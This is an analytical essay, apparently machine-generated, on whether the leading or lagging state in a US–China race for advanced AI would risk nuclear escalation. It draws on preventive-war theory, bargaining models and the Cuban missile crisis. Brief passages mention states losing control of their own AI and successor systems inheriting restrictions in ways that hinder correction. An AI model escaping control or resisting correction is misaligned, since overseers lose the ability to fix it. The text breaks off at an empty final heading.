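# Which Side of an AI Race Would Be More Willing to Risk Nuclear Escalation

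## The question, the two sides and the terms

The United States and China are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence, and both have nuclear weapons. Several American companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Some researchers expect that the first state to acquire AGI will gain a large military and economic advantage over the other. That expectation could cause a war even if it is wrong.

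The question is which government in an AI race would accept a greater risk of nuclear war, the one that is behind or the one that is ahead. The government that is behind might learn that its rival may be six months from AGI, and that it cannot catch up in that time. It could wait and risk living under the rival's terms for decades, or try to stop the rival's project and accept some chance of nuclear war. The government that is ahead might learn that its lead will be gone within a year. It could accept losing the lead, or use it while it lasts, again at some risk of nuclear war.

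Analysts have started to treat such situations as practical problems. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers a phase in which one state is "on the cusp of AGI" and the other is not. It recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from reaching AGI. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest start from the opposite case, in which the United States is about to reach AGI and its adversaries consider attacking. They write that an adversary could judge the risk of nuclear escalation worth taking to avoid a threat to its sovereignty.

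In both of those scenarios, the state that fears losing the race decides whether to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask more broadly whether AGI could also tempt a state into war to secure its advantages for itself.

### The two states and their nuclear forces

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but research on an AGI race deals mostly with the United States and China. The 2026 count in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the United States about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile. About 1,770 of these are on missiles or at air bases. Another 1,342 retired warheads await dismantling, for a total of 5,042. The same count gives China about 620 warheads, perhaps 34 of them deployed. *World nuclear forces*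 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also gives 620 for China, but the same researchers produce both estimates, so they are not independent.

China's arsenal is growing fast, and its size is fairly uncertain. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, puts it at about 290 warheads in 2019, and the US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Even that would be only about a quarter of the current American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, could not reproduce the Pentagon's current count of over 600 warheads from the forces they could observe. They reached it only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos.

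Deterrence depends less on how many nuclear weapons a country has than on how many would survive an attack. A second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and destroy the attacker's cities. In an article on AGI and deterrence, Goldstein and Salib credit this threat with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, because whichever country attacked could expect the other to destroy it in return.

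According to Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, Chinese leaders have also long judged their nuclear force by whether it could reliably strike back. Zhang attributes the buildup mainly to fear that American weapons aimed at China's missiles, together with American missile defences, could take that ability away. Some American officials and analysts think China instead wants parity or a means of coercing its neighbours. Beijing maintains a policy of no first use, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. If Zhang is right, AI that made Chinese missiles easier to find or shoot down would threaten the ability the buildup is meant to protect.

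### Being behind and expecting to decline

The leader is the state ahead at a given moment in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and the laggard is the state behind. These labels refer only to AI, so a leader can still trail in ships, factories and warheads. A power shift is an expected change in two states' relative ability to win a war or to coerce each other. A declining state expects to become weaker relative to its rival.

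A breakthrough in AI does not shift power by itself. CNAS stresses that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, at a cost that compares well with other ways of doing so. The attempt might sometimes fail. CNAS also lists loss of control over the AI among the ways AGI could change the balance of power, and a state that lost control of its own system could end up weaker for having built it.

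The most extreme forecasts concern superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Some authors think that a state that alone had such a system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, and to keep that position. Patell and Guest are doubtful, noting that the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level and that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

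In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will produce neither a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against one. No attacker could test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movement and other means of delivery. The argument is strong on what AI could physically do but less reassuring about what governments might do, because, as the RAND analyst Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly believes its missiles are about to become useless has the same motive to act as one that is right.

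Being behind in AI is different from expecting to decline, because expectations concern the future. Either the leading state or the one behind can be the one that expects to decline, as the following examples show.

| | Expects to gain ground | Expects to lose ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader in AI** | Its best systems speed up its own AI research, so a small lead grows into a large one. | It has better models, but its rival is putting AI into military use faster. |
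| **Laggard in AI** | It expects to match the leader's models within a few years, or to gain an advantage outside AI. | It expects the leader to reach AGI first and to use it against the laggard's nuclear forces. |

Patell and Guest give the reasoning for both cells on the left. They describe compounding effects that could widen a small American lead, but also note that adversaries might see any American dominance as temporary because they expect to catch up or find other strengths. The case of the leader losing ground gets less attention, but The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warns that a three-month gap between the best models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at turning AI into military operations.

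Power in this sense is relative, so the two states cannot both be losing ground to each other, but both can believe they are. If each overestimates the other's secret projects, for instance, both belong in the right-hand column and have a reason to act soon.

A state in that column may face a closing window, a period in which it can still act from an advantage it expects to lose. A leader faces one when a rival is about to match its models. A laggard can face one too if its advantage is in something other than AI, such as a second-strike force that works today but might not in five years.

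### Preventive and preemptive attack

In everyday speech and much official language, "preemptive" describes any attack made in anticipation of a threat. Scholars use the term more narrowly. RAND's *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006), a study for the US Air Force, uses it for an attack based on the belief that the enemy is about to attack and that it is better to strike first than second. The standard example is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which began the Six-Day War.

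A state launches a preventive attack when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq is a classic case. Under international law, a truly preemptive attack counts as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not.

RAND treats the two as ends of a continuum and argues that either kind of attack is more attractive when the attacker is more certain that the enemy will eventually strike, and when striking first would give it a larger advantage. For a preventive attack, that advantage depends on how the relative strength of the two sides will change before the enemy would choose to fight. Bombing a data centre while a rival trains a new AI model there would be preventive, because an unfinished model is not an attack. The uncertainty is also larger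 than in RAND's examples, since the attacker has to guess both what the model will be able to do and what the rival will want to do with it.

An AI race could nevertheless push states towards the preemptive end. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, warns that a state may feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Even if the rival had no plan to attack, the threatened state would have only a short time before its weapons could no longer deter, and to that state this would feel much like an imminent attack.

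### Risking nuclear war without choosing it

A government can risk nuclear war even if it regards nuclear war as the worst possible outcome. It chooses an act, perhaps a limited one, that might set off a chain of responses ending in nuclear use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act of sabotage has a one-in-five chance of provoking conventional strikes, and that such strikes have a one-in-ten chance of leading to nuclear war. The sabotage then carries a 2 percent risk of nuclear war, yet officials could approve it without anyone proposing to use a nuclear weapon. If the war came, it would be a case of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows into a nuclear war that neither side set out to cause.

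India took such a risk in May 2025, when it attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles. SIPRI reports that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. India was willing to risk an escalation that it plainly did not want. We cannot judge from the outcome how large the risk was, because even a very dangerous gamble can succeed.

The actions open to a state in an AI race vary widely in visibility, and covert sabotage is the least visible. Agents might damage a data centre's power supply, tamper with equipment or kill key researchers. Mueller points out that the victim may not be able to tell who was responsible, which weakens any threat to retaliate. This uncertainty makes sabotage tempting, but it also means the victim might retaliate against the wrong party or mistake an accident for an attack.

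Cyberattacks raise the same problem of attribution. They are central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the proposal, describes sabotage ranging from cyberattacks on foreign data centres to physical strikes on the computing and energy sites that frontier training needs.

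A state could also target its rival's chip supply. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a Chinese blockade of the island would hurt American developers without an attack on American soil. The United States would have to accept the loss or send ships to break the blockade, which would bring the two navies into direct contact. Nuclear weapons have been a factor in Taiwan crises before. Zhang traces China's 1955 decision to build the bomb to the nuclear threats it felt it had faced in the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises.

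Open conventional strikes on data centres would be a much bigger step. The CNAS report raises the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI first, though it formally recommends only an exercise. Critics widely called the idea reckless, according to *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI hazards. Data centres are already targets in war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but neither country has nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that saw missiles coming towards it would have minutes to judge what they carried, and with some missiles it could not tell from the outside. China's DF-26, for example, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

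Finally, a government can put its nuclear forces on alert, to warn off the rival or to protect its weapons while it does something else. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert at any time, nearly all of them American or Russian, while China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers. An American alert would therefore add to a force that is already partly ready to fire, whereas a Chinese alert would mean taking warheads out of storage and fitting them to missiles, possibly in view of American satellites. Chinese commanders might intend this only as protection against a first strike, but American commanders would have to consider that it was preparation for one. A crisis that began with a preventive act against a computing project could then give both sides a reason to preempt.

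## Why a state that expects to weaken may fight now

Political scientists call a declining state's reason for attacking early the preventive motive. The standard account comes from Jack Levy, a scholar of the causes of war. His *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) traces the motive to leaders who see their military power declining relative to a rival's and fear the consequences. His *Preventive War* (2011) says these consequences include weaker bargaining power, growing demands from the rival and the risk of fighting later in worse conditions.

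Levy uses "preventive war" only for force meant to stop a state's military position from worsening relative to a rival's. What the two states are disputing is secondary. This deliberately narrow definition excludes bombing a rival's data centres to protect exports or prestige, and Levy lists covert action among the alternatives to preventive war. But a covert attack on an AI project could have the same motive and could lead to open war, so the reasoning still applies.

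Levy prefers the term "preventive motive" to "preventive war" because wars have several causes, and a war would fully deserve the label only if the motive alone had been enough to cause it. Levy can think of no such case. Britain did not fight the United States when American power overtook its own at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programmes during the Cold War. A state's expectation that it will fall behind because of AI therefore strengthens one reason for attacking, but is not enough to predict an attack.

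### What makes the motive stronger

In the 1987 article, the strength of the motive depends on four expectations: how fast the state will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a future war is, and how likely the state is to win a war now with acceptable losses. The later article adds that leaders react more strongly to a shift they think is permanent. Britain appeased Germany in the mid-1930s largely because it expected Germany's advantage to be temporary.

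In some forecasts of superintelligence, the leading state gains an extremely large and permanent advantage within months. Speed matters partly because it leaves a rival little time for alternatives to fighting. Over ten years, the rival could build up its own forces, find allies or come to terms with the leading state, but it could do little of this in six months. Leaders who do not know how powerful another state will become may also judge this by how fast it is rising.

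A limited shift in power can be enough to prompt an attack if it takes the rival across an important military threshold. Levy's clearest example is the nuclear threshold, which Israel tried to keep Iraq from crossing in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Another is Japan's decision to attack Russia in 1904, when the Trans-Siberian Railway was about to let Russia move far more troops to East Asia. Anyone can see whether a railway is finished, but there is no agreed point at which a system counts as AGI. Kreps and colleagues let each contributor to their collection define the term separately. Two governments could look at the same model and disagree about whether its developer had crossed the threshold.

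A state also has more reason to act if it expects the rival to exploit its new strength, perhaps because the two already have a territorial dispute. Taiwan is an obvious candidate for such a dispute between the United States and China.

A state that fears waiting must also consider whether an attack would work. Levy lists three considerations for a limited strike: whether and how the target will respond, whether the strike will stop its progress, and how soon it could rebuild. The last makes AI look like a poor target. Bombing a data centre would destroy expensive chips, but the research and trained staff may survive, and a developer with copies of its models elsewhere could resume work. An attacker might run a serious risk of war to gain a few months. A government that thought it needed only a little longer to catch up could still consider those months worth having.

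The need to win also explains why weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals, though Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an important exception. Levy allows that any declining state may act preventively but thinks the leading state may do so more often. A state that is overwhelmingly stronger than its rival also has less reason to attack, because the rival does not yet threaten its position.

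People's attitudes to loss probably make a declining state more likely to fight. In experiments, people tend to choose a gamble over a certain loss, even when the gamble is worse on average. Levy infers that leaders who see decline as certain may accept a very risky war, while the leaders of a rising state, who expect a nearly certain gain, should be cautious. The strategist Bernard Brodie, however, thought that politicians seldom risk everything for a speculative long-term benefit. Elected leaders also have less reason to fight because they can usually leave the consequences of delay to a successor. That may be less true in an AI race. If the shift in power takes eighteen months, a leader who declines to act will probably still be in office when the consequences arrive.

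### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

War harms both sides, and the rising state has good reason to avoid one while it is still weak. It could offer the declining state concessions so large that it would gain nothing by attacking. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states sometimes fail to reach an agreement that would leave both better off than a war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares the situation to a contract dispute. Going to court is expensive, so both parties should prefer arbitration if it would give each the same chance of winning as a court would. But arbitration settles the dispute only if the loser has to accept the result and can't go to court anyway. States have no court above them that could hold them to a bargain.

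Fearon concludes that rational states fail to agree for two main reasons. They may have an incentive to hide or exaggerate what they know about their own strength or resolve, or they may face a commitment problem. The commitment problem that leads to preventive war is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Fearon's model shows how this leads to an attack. In each period, the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. Once the rising state has grown stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state will accept without fighting. Until then, the most it can concede is to demand nothing. The declining state attacks if that temporary concession is worth less to it than what it could gain by fighting while it is still strong. This happens even though the two states agree about who is stronger, understand each other's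 motives and would both like to avoid the losses from war.

The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. An Iraq that kept Kuwait and controlled much of the world's oil would have had considerable leverage over the American economy, though nobody thought it would go on to invade the United States. Similarly, China would have a motive to fight now if it expected an American AGI to let the United States dictate terms on Taiwan, trade or weapons, even without the threat of an invasion.

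Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not get worse, and it would have no need to fight now. A second-strike force partly solves this problem, because a state that can destroy its rival's cities can refuse at least the demands that threaten its survival. AI that seemed likely to find the state's submarines or shoot down its missiles would take away that ability, so it would give the state a stronger reason to act early than AI that only made the rival richer.

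Powell asks how large a power shift has to be. Let d be the share of the disputed benefits that a war destroys, and let Δ (delta) be the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the state gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, an attack is worthwhile only if the state's chance of winning would fall by more than 25 percentage points, and if war destroys half, no fall is large enough.

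A gradual shift in power is less dangerous because the declining state can make a small concession at each step, and no single step is worth fighting a war over. A sudden shift is harder to handle this way, so the risk of war depends partly on whether AI shifts power in small steps over many years or in one jump.

Powell argues that states can make a deal even over a prize they cannot divide, which some people might consider superintelligence to be. If each state has an even chance of winning a war for the prize, both would do better to toss a coin for it and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the toss may refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

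Powell also describes how a state that can deter its rival indefinitely may still be tempted to fight because it finds the expense unbearable. In 1953, when the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union could drive his country to war or dictatorship. He wrote to his secretary of state that Americans might then have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. A state leading in AI that had to spend enormous sums every year to stay ahead could reason the same way.

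These models predict that rising states will keep the peace and let their power grow, but *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway. The commitment problem is one of several causes of war, but it seems to fit an AI race unusually well. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that it contributes to a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

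### A worked example

Suppose that what the two states are contesting is worth 1 today and F in all the years to come, and that the winner of a war takes everything. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war later with probability p2. Either war would cost it c. Fighting now is then worth

p1(1 + F) − c.

If the state waits, the rival can buy it off for the moment by leaving it the whole of today's stake. Later the rival takes all it can. It leaves the state only what the state could get by fighting at that point, which is p2F − c, or nothing if that number is negative, since the state would sooner give in than fight a war that left it worse off. Waiting is worth

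1 + max(0, p2F − c).

The state fights if the first amount is larger than the second. The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for the United States or China. In every row, F is 9 and p2 is 0.1, so most of the value lies in the future and the state will have only a 10% chance of winning later.

| Chance of winning now (p1) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Choice |
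|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Fight |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Fight |

The top row illustrates the commitment problem. If war also costs the rival 1, fighting now is worth 4 to each side, so both would prefer any division of the total of 10 that gives each more than 4. But the declining state can collect only 1 today, so it would have to trust the rival to give it more than 3 of the future 9. By then the rival would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war, so fighting would be worth 7.1 to it, while keeping the promise would leave it with less than 6.

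Raising the cost of war to 5 makes the same state wait. With an even chance of winning, it will fight only if war costs less than 4. If it were certain to win, it would accept a cost of up to 9. A nuclear war that destroyed the state's main cities would surely cost more than that, so a government that is nearly certain an attack will lead to nuclear war should not choose to attack. Leaders might value their independence far more highly than these numbers allow, but a country that lost its cities would keep little independence either. The calculation changes if nuclear war is only a possible result of the attack, because the expected cost is then much lower.

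The state in the bottom row has a better chance of winning now, so the highest cost it will accept is 7 instead of 4, and it fights at a cost that kept the other state at peace. Being stronger today makes a state more willing to fight a preventive war, if it expects to be just as weak tomorrow. Dale Copeland has built a general theory of major war on a similar idea. "Stronger" here means more likely to win a war or stop the rival's project, not ahead in AI, so a laggard with a large army and good saboteurs could have the higher p1.

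The result in the bottom row depends on the harsh assumption that the rival keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting later. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers and so keeps those savings itself. It would therefore not fight if war meant losing the equivalent of half of everything at stake, as it does here. If the state in the bottom row could count on the rival to give it more than 2 of the future 9, it would wait.

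### Could the future winner promise restraint?

Patell and Guest have doubts about a decisive strategic advantage, but they suppose that the United States is on course for one and wants to convince its adversaries that it would not use it for "trampling", their term for destroying an adversary's sovereignty. Their proposal, which they call restraint, is meant to serve American interests, since the United States would suffer badly even in a war it won.

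The "power-shift problem" makes an ordinary promise hard to trust. A country's behavior today, when others can punish it, is weak evidence of how it would behave when they no longer could. Penalties also lose their force, because a sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed.

The type-shift problem is that the United States' aims may change, either under a new president or under the same president once domination becomes easy. An adversary could therefore believe everything an American government says about its present intentions and still have good reason to attack.

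One way to make a promise more believable is to attach a cost to it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal:

- **Tying hands** means arranging to suffer a cost if you break the promise, for example by making it so publicly that breaking it would ruin your reputation.
- **Sunk costs** are costs you pay now whatever you do later.
- **Installment costs** also fall due whatever you do, but in the future.
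- **Reducible costs** are costs you pay now and recover if you keep the promise, like a deposit.

Their appendix tests these in a simple game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal of size m. The adversary then decides whether to launch a preventive attack, which lowers each side's payoff by c. If it does not attack, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it raises an aggressive United States' payoff by V_D and lowers the adversary's by V_B, which is more than c.

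Sunk and installment costs do not help the adversary tell whether the United States is aggressive or restrained. An aggressive country has at least as much to gain from avoiding an early attack as a restrained one, because it expects to dominate afterwards. It will readily accept the costs, wait and then break its word. Any costs high enough to deter it would deter a restrained country too.

In the basic game, tying hands can work only if V_D ≤ m, meaning that the penalty for breaking the promise (m) is at least as large as everything an aggressive country would gain by breaking it (V_D). Both kinds of country then make the promise and keep it, so the adversary still does not know which kind it faces but does not need to. Reducible costs work under the same condition.

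That condition is hard to meet when the gain is domination of the world. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter less to a state that no longer needed their cooperation. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promise, because ruling as a hated tyrant is worse than getting rich in peace, but that this probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

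Patell and Guest therefore suggest something more like a deposit, in which the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its adversary. Patell and Guest acknowledge that it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to this today.

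A large enough penalty does not settle the type-shift problem. Suppose there is a probability p that a restrained United States turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The adversary will refrain from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V_B.

If a preventive attack would be half as bad for the adversary as being trampled, the adversary can tolerate up to a 50 percent chance of betrayal. If it thinks it can sabotage the American project at a twentieth of the harm of being trampled, it can tolerate only 5 percent. The danger of nuclear war therefore makes the adversary more willing to accept promises, while sabotage that looks low-risk and deniable makes it less willing. The game probably overstates the temptation to attack, because preventive attacks in it always succeed, whereas real sabotage could fail.

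### Making betrayal impossible

Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option of trampling instead of penalizing it. The United States might build AI systems that can't do what trampling requires, such as designing revolutionary weapons, or that refuse to do it even when the government asks. It might also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. An adversary that was sure of such a guarantee would no longer need to fear American intentions.

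An adversary would find it hard to be sure that American AI systems would refuse particular requests, partly because developers cannot yet make AI systems do so reliably. It would also have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that the United States had no secret ones, which could mean tracking much of the computing power in the country. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, see a similar obstacle to arms control. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

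Even a perfect inspection would cover only the systems that exist at the time. A harmless-looking research system might help invent a weapon that works without AI, or build a successor without its own restrictions. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its restrictions on to the next, but warn that this could lock in bad rules as firmly as good ones and make it harder to correct a system that has gone wrong.

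In the nearer term, they recommend combining several weaker measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations. Regular diplomacy could show whether American aims were changing, which bears directly on the type-shift problem. Some of these steps could backfire. For instance, new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince an adversary that such weapons were about to appear.

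### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

The hardest case is an adversary that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that Washington wants to use it. Patell and Guest think real adversaries will be much less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that Washington would use it against them.

These doubts multiply, so even a promise the adversary mostly doubts could be enough to keep it from attacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the adversary would tolerate a 20 percent chance of being trampled. If the adversary is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States has to persuade it that the chance of betrayal is no more than 20 percent. Now suppose the adversary sees a 50 percent chance that the advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that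 the United States would get it. The chance that the United States gains the advantage is then only 25 percent, and the adversary can wait even if it puts the chance of betrayal at 80 percent.

The promise also may not have to be permanent. An adversary that expects to catch up in five years needs to believe in American restraint for only those five years. This makes restraint a more practical policy than the formal results alone suggest, though it depends on the adversary staying uncertain. If the United States demonstrated a system that could plainly disarm its rivals, their safety would depend much more on its earlier promises.

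Patell and Guest write about an American lead and leave promises by other countries to future research. The same logic would apply if the United States were ahead in AI but expected China to overtake it. As the rising state, China would have to convince American officials that it would not exploit an advantage it did not yet have. They would have the same reasons to doubt that promise as Chinese leaders would have to doubt an American one.

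If promises fail, the rising state can make an attack on itself less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict. In the worked example, this would lower p1, the declining state's chance of success. At a cost of 5, the declining state attacks if that chance is 80 percent but waits if it is 50 percent, even though it trusts its rival no more than before.

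## Copeland's theory that strong states fearing decline take the risks

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is a militarily dominant one that expects to decline.

Copeland defines a "major war" as one that all the great powers fight at the highest intensity and that could destroy at least one of them. In the Chinese-language review *Another Realist Reading of the Origins of Major War*, Wei Zongyou (2002) counts ten conflicts that Copeland puts in this class, from Athens against Sparta to the Cold War. A nuclear war between the United States and China would nearly meet this definition even if Russia stayed out.

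### What a declining state weighs

Copeland calls the argument dynamic differentials theory. A "differential" is the gap in military power between two great powers, and "dynamic" refers to how they expect that gap to change. Copeland assumes that states are rational, seek only their own security, and cannot know what their rivals will want in the future.

The expected trend depends partly on two other kinds of power: economic power, which is a state's total output, and potential power, which is what it could later turn into output, such as population, raw materials, technology and education. According to Wei, Copeland thinks decline is deep and hard to reverse when a state's economic, technological and social base is stagnating, or when a state has a strong army but a weaker economy and less potential power than its rival. A state in either position will generally turn to preventive war.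 Copeland calls a temporary setback, as when a rival does well in an arms race or gains an ally, a "power oscillation". A state facing one may take a hard line or start a crisis, but will rarely go to war.

A declining state can reassure its rival, do nothing, strengthen deterrence, start a crisis to force the rival to back down, or attack. The tougher policies may do more to halt the decline, but they are more likely to set off a war that neither side wanted.

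Three things govern the choice: whether a hard line can stop the decline, how much it raises the chance of inadvertent war, and how likely the rival is to attack later. A simplified calculation, which is not Copeland's own, shows how they interact. Suppose a crisis has a probability q of ending in inadvertent war, and that if it does not, the rival will attack later with probability a. The state's total risk of war is then

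q + (1 − q)a.

If the state waits, q is zero and its total risk is just the chance of a later attack. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Risk if it waits | Risk of war in the crisis (q) | Risk of later attack after the crisis (a) | Total risk with a crisis | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis would largely stop the decline | 20% | 5% | 5% | 9.75% | Crisis |
| A crisis would not stop the decline | 20% | 5% | 20% | 24% | Wait |
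| A crisis could easily get out of hand | 20% | 20% | 5% | 24% | Wait |
| The rival is unlikely to attack later | 4% | 5% | 1% | 5.95% | Wait |

The second row is less reassuring than it looks, because a state that cannot stop its decline through a crisis has to choose between accepting the decline and going to war. Copeland explains deliberate major wars this way. Between two nuclear powers, a deliberate war would be self-defeating, so starting a crisis is the more relevant option.

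### Two great powers or several

When there are several great powers, Copeland expects a declining state to start a major war only if it has a large military advantage. A long war against an equal would exhaust it while other powers stayed out and grew relatively stronger, and some of them might join its enemy. When there are only two great powers, there is no third state to worry about, and Copeland writes that a declining state can then attack "even when only roughly equal, and sometimes even if it is second-ranked".

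Copeland therefore does not restrict preventive war to the strongest state. If only two powers mattered, a state that was behind in AI and also weaker militarily could still attack. The historical support for this is thin, however, because none of Copeland's two-power wars before the twentieth century shows a much weaker state attacking. Those wars are Sparta against Athens, Carthage against Rome, and France against the Habsburgs, and he describes the two sides in each as essentially equal when war came.

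It is also unclear whether the AI race counts as a two-power system. Only the United States and China seem to be in contention for AGI, but Russia has a nuclear arsenal about as large as the American one and could be the strongest state left after a nuclear war between the other two. If Chinese or American leaders took this possibility seriously, Copeland's stricter condition would apply, and China could not meet it with its present forces.

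### Germany in 1914

The First World War is Copeland's main example of a strong state that feared decline. After 1904, German leaders believed their army was superior, but Russia was industrialising fast and had far more people and land. As Wei summarises the argument, German leaders concluded that the balance of power would shift towards Russia, prepared for a preventive war, and used the assassination at Sarajevo to start it while blaming Russia and France.

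Copeland rejects other scholars' explanations of the same events as a miscalculation among many rival powers, a bid for dominance by a rising Germany, or an attempt by its rulers to escape a domestic crisis. Wei admires the archival work but suspects readers may not accept that fear of Russia was the main cause of either world war. The claim is especially hard to accept for the Second World War, because it gives Hitler's ideology only a minor role.

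### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is closer to the AI race because both sides had nuclear weapons. In 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, puts the American arsenal at about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,000. The Soviet Union was especially short of missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, with only a few dozen. It planned about 40 launchers for Cuba. Missiles fired from there would have arrived quickly and from the south, where the United States had no missile-warning radar, so they could have hit American bombers on the ground.

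President Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October. His advisers discussed diplomacy, a blockade, air strikes and an invasion. An air strike might have eliminated the missiles quickly, but the air force could not promise to destroy them all, and the strike would have killed Soviet soldiers. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He announced it on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, while the US military prepared to attack if the Soviets refused.

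Copeland argues that in each key crisis of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw its own decline started the dangerous phase. In the Cuban missile crisis, that state was the United States. Khrushchev had hoped to finish deploying the missiles in secret, and Kennedy turned the deployment into a public confrontation. The American setback was what Copeland calls an oscillation, a short-term loss of relative power, since the United States had the larger economy and was building long-range missiles much faster. Kennedy's choice fits the theory well because he accepted a serious risk of war to reverse the loss, but tried a blockade first instead of attacking.

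The risk was large. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the odds of war between one in three and even. On 27 October alone, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

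Copeland's reading is weakest on Kennedy's motive. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy on the first day that he personally thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance, though the military chiefs thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against such a deployment a month earlier. Bernstein quotes Kennedy as saying that first day, "Last month I should have said we don't care." Having given the warning, Kennedy thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. He was comparing the danger of acting with the danger of waiting, much as Copeland describes, but the loss he feared was at least partly one of credibility. A government that had publicly declared a rival's AGI unacceptable could put itself in the same position.

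Khrushchev led the weaker state in the Cuban missile crisis, yet he took the first great risk, partly to offset a growing American lead in missiles. The United States, the stronger state, then took a great risk to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The crisis therefore supports Copeland's claim that strong states will run nuclear risks over a shift in power, but it is poor evidence that weak states are more careful.

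### Does the rising state start the war?

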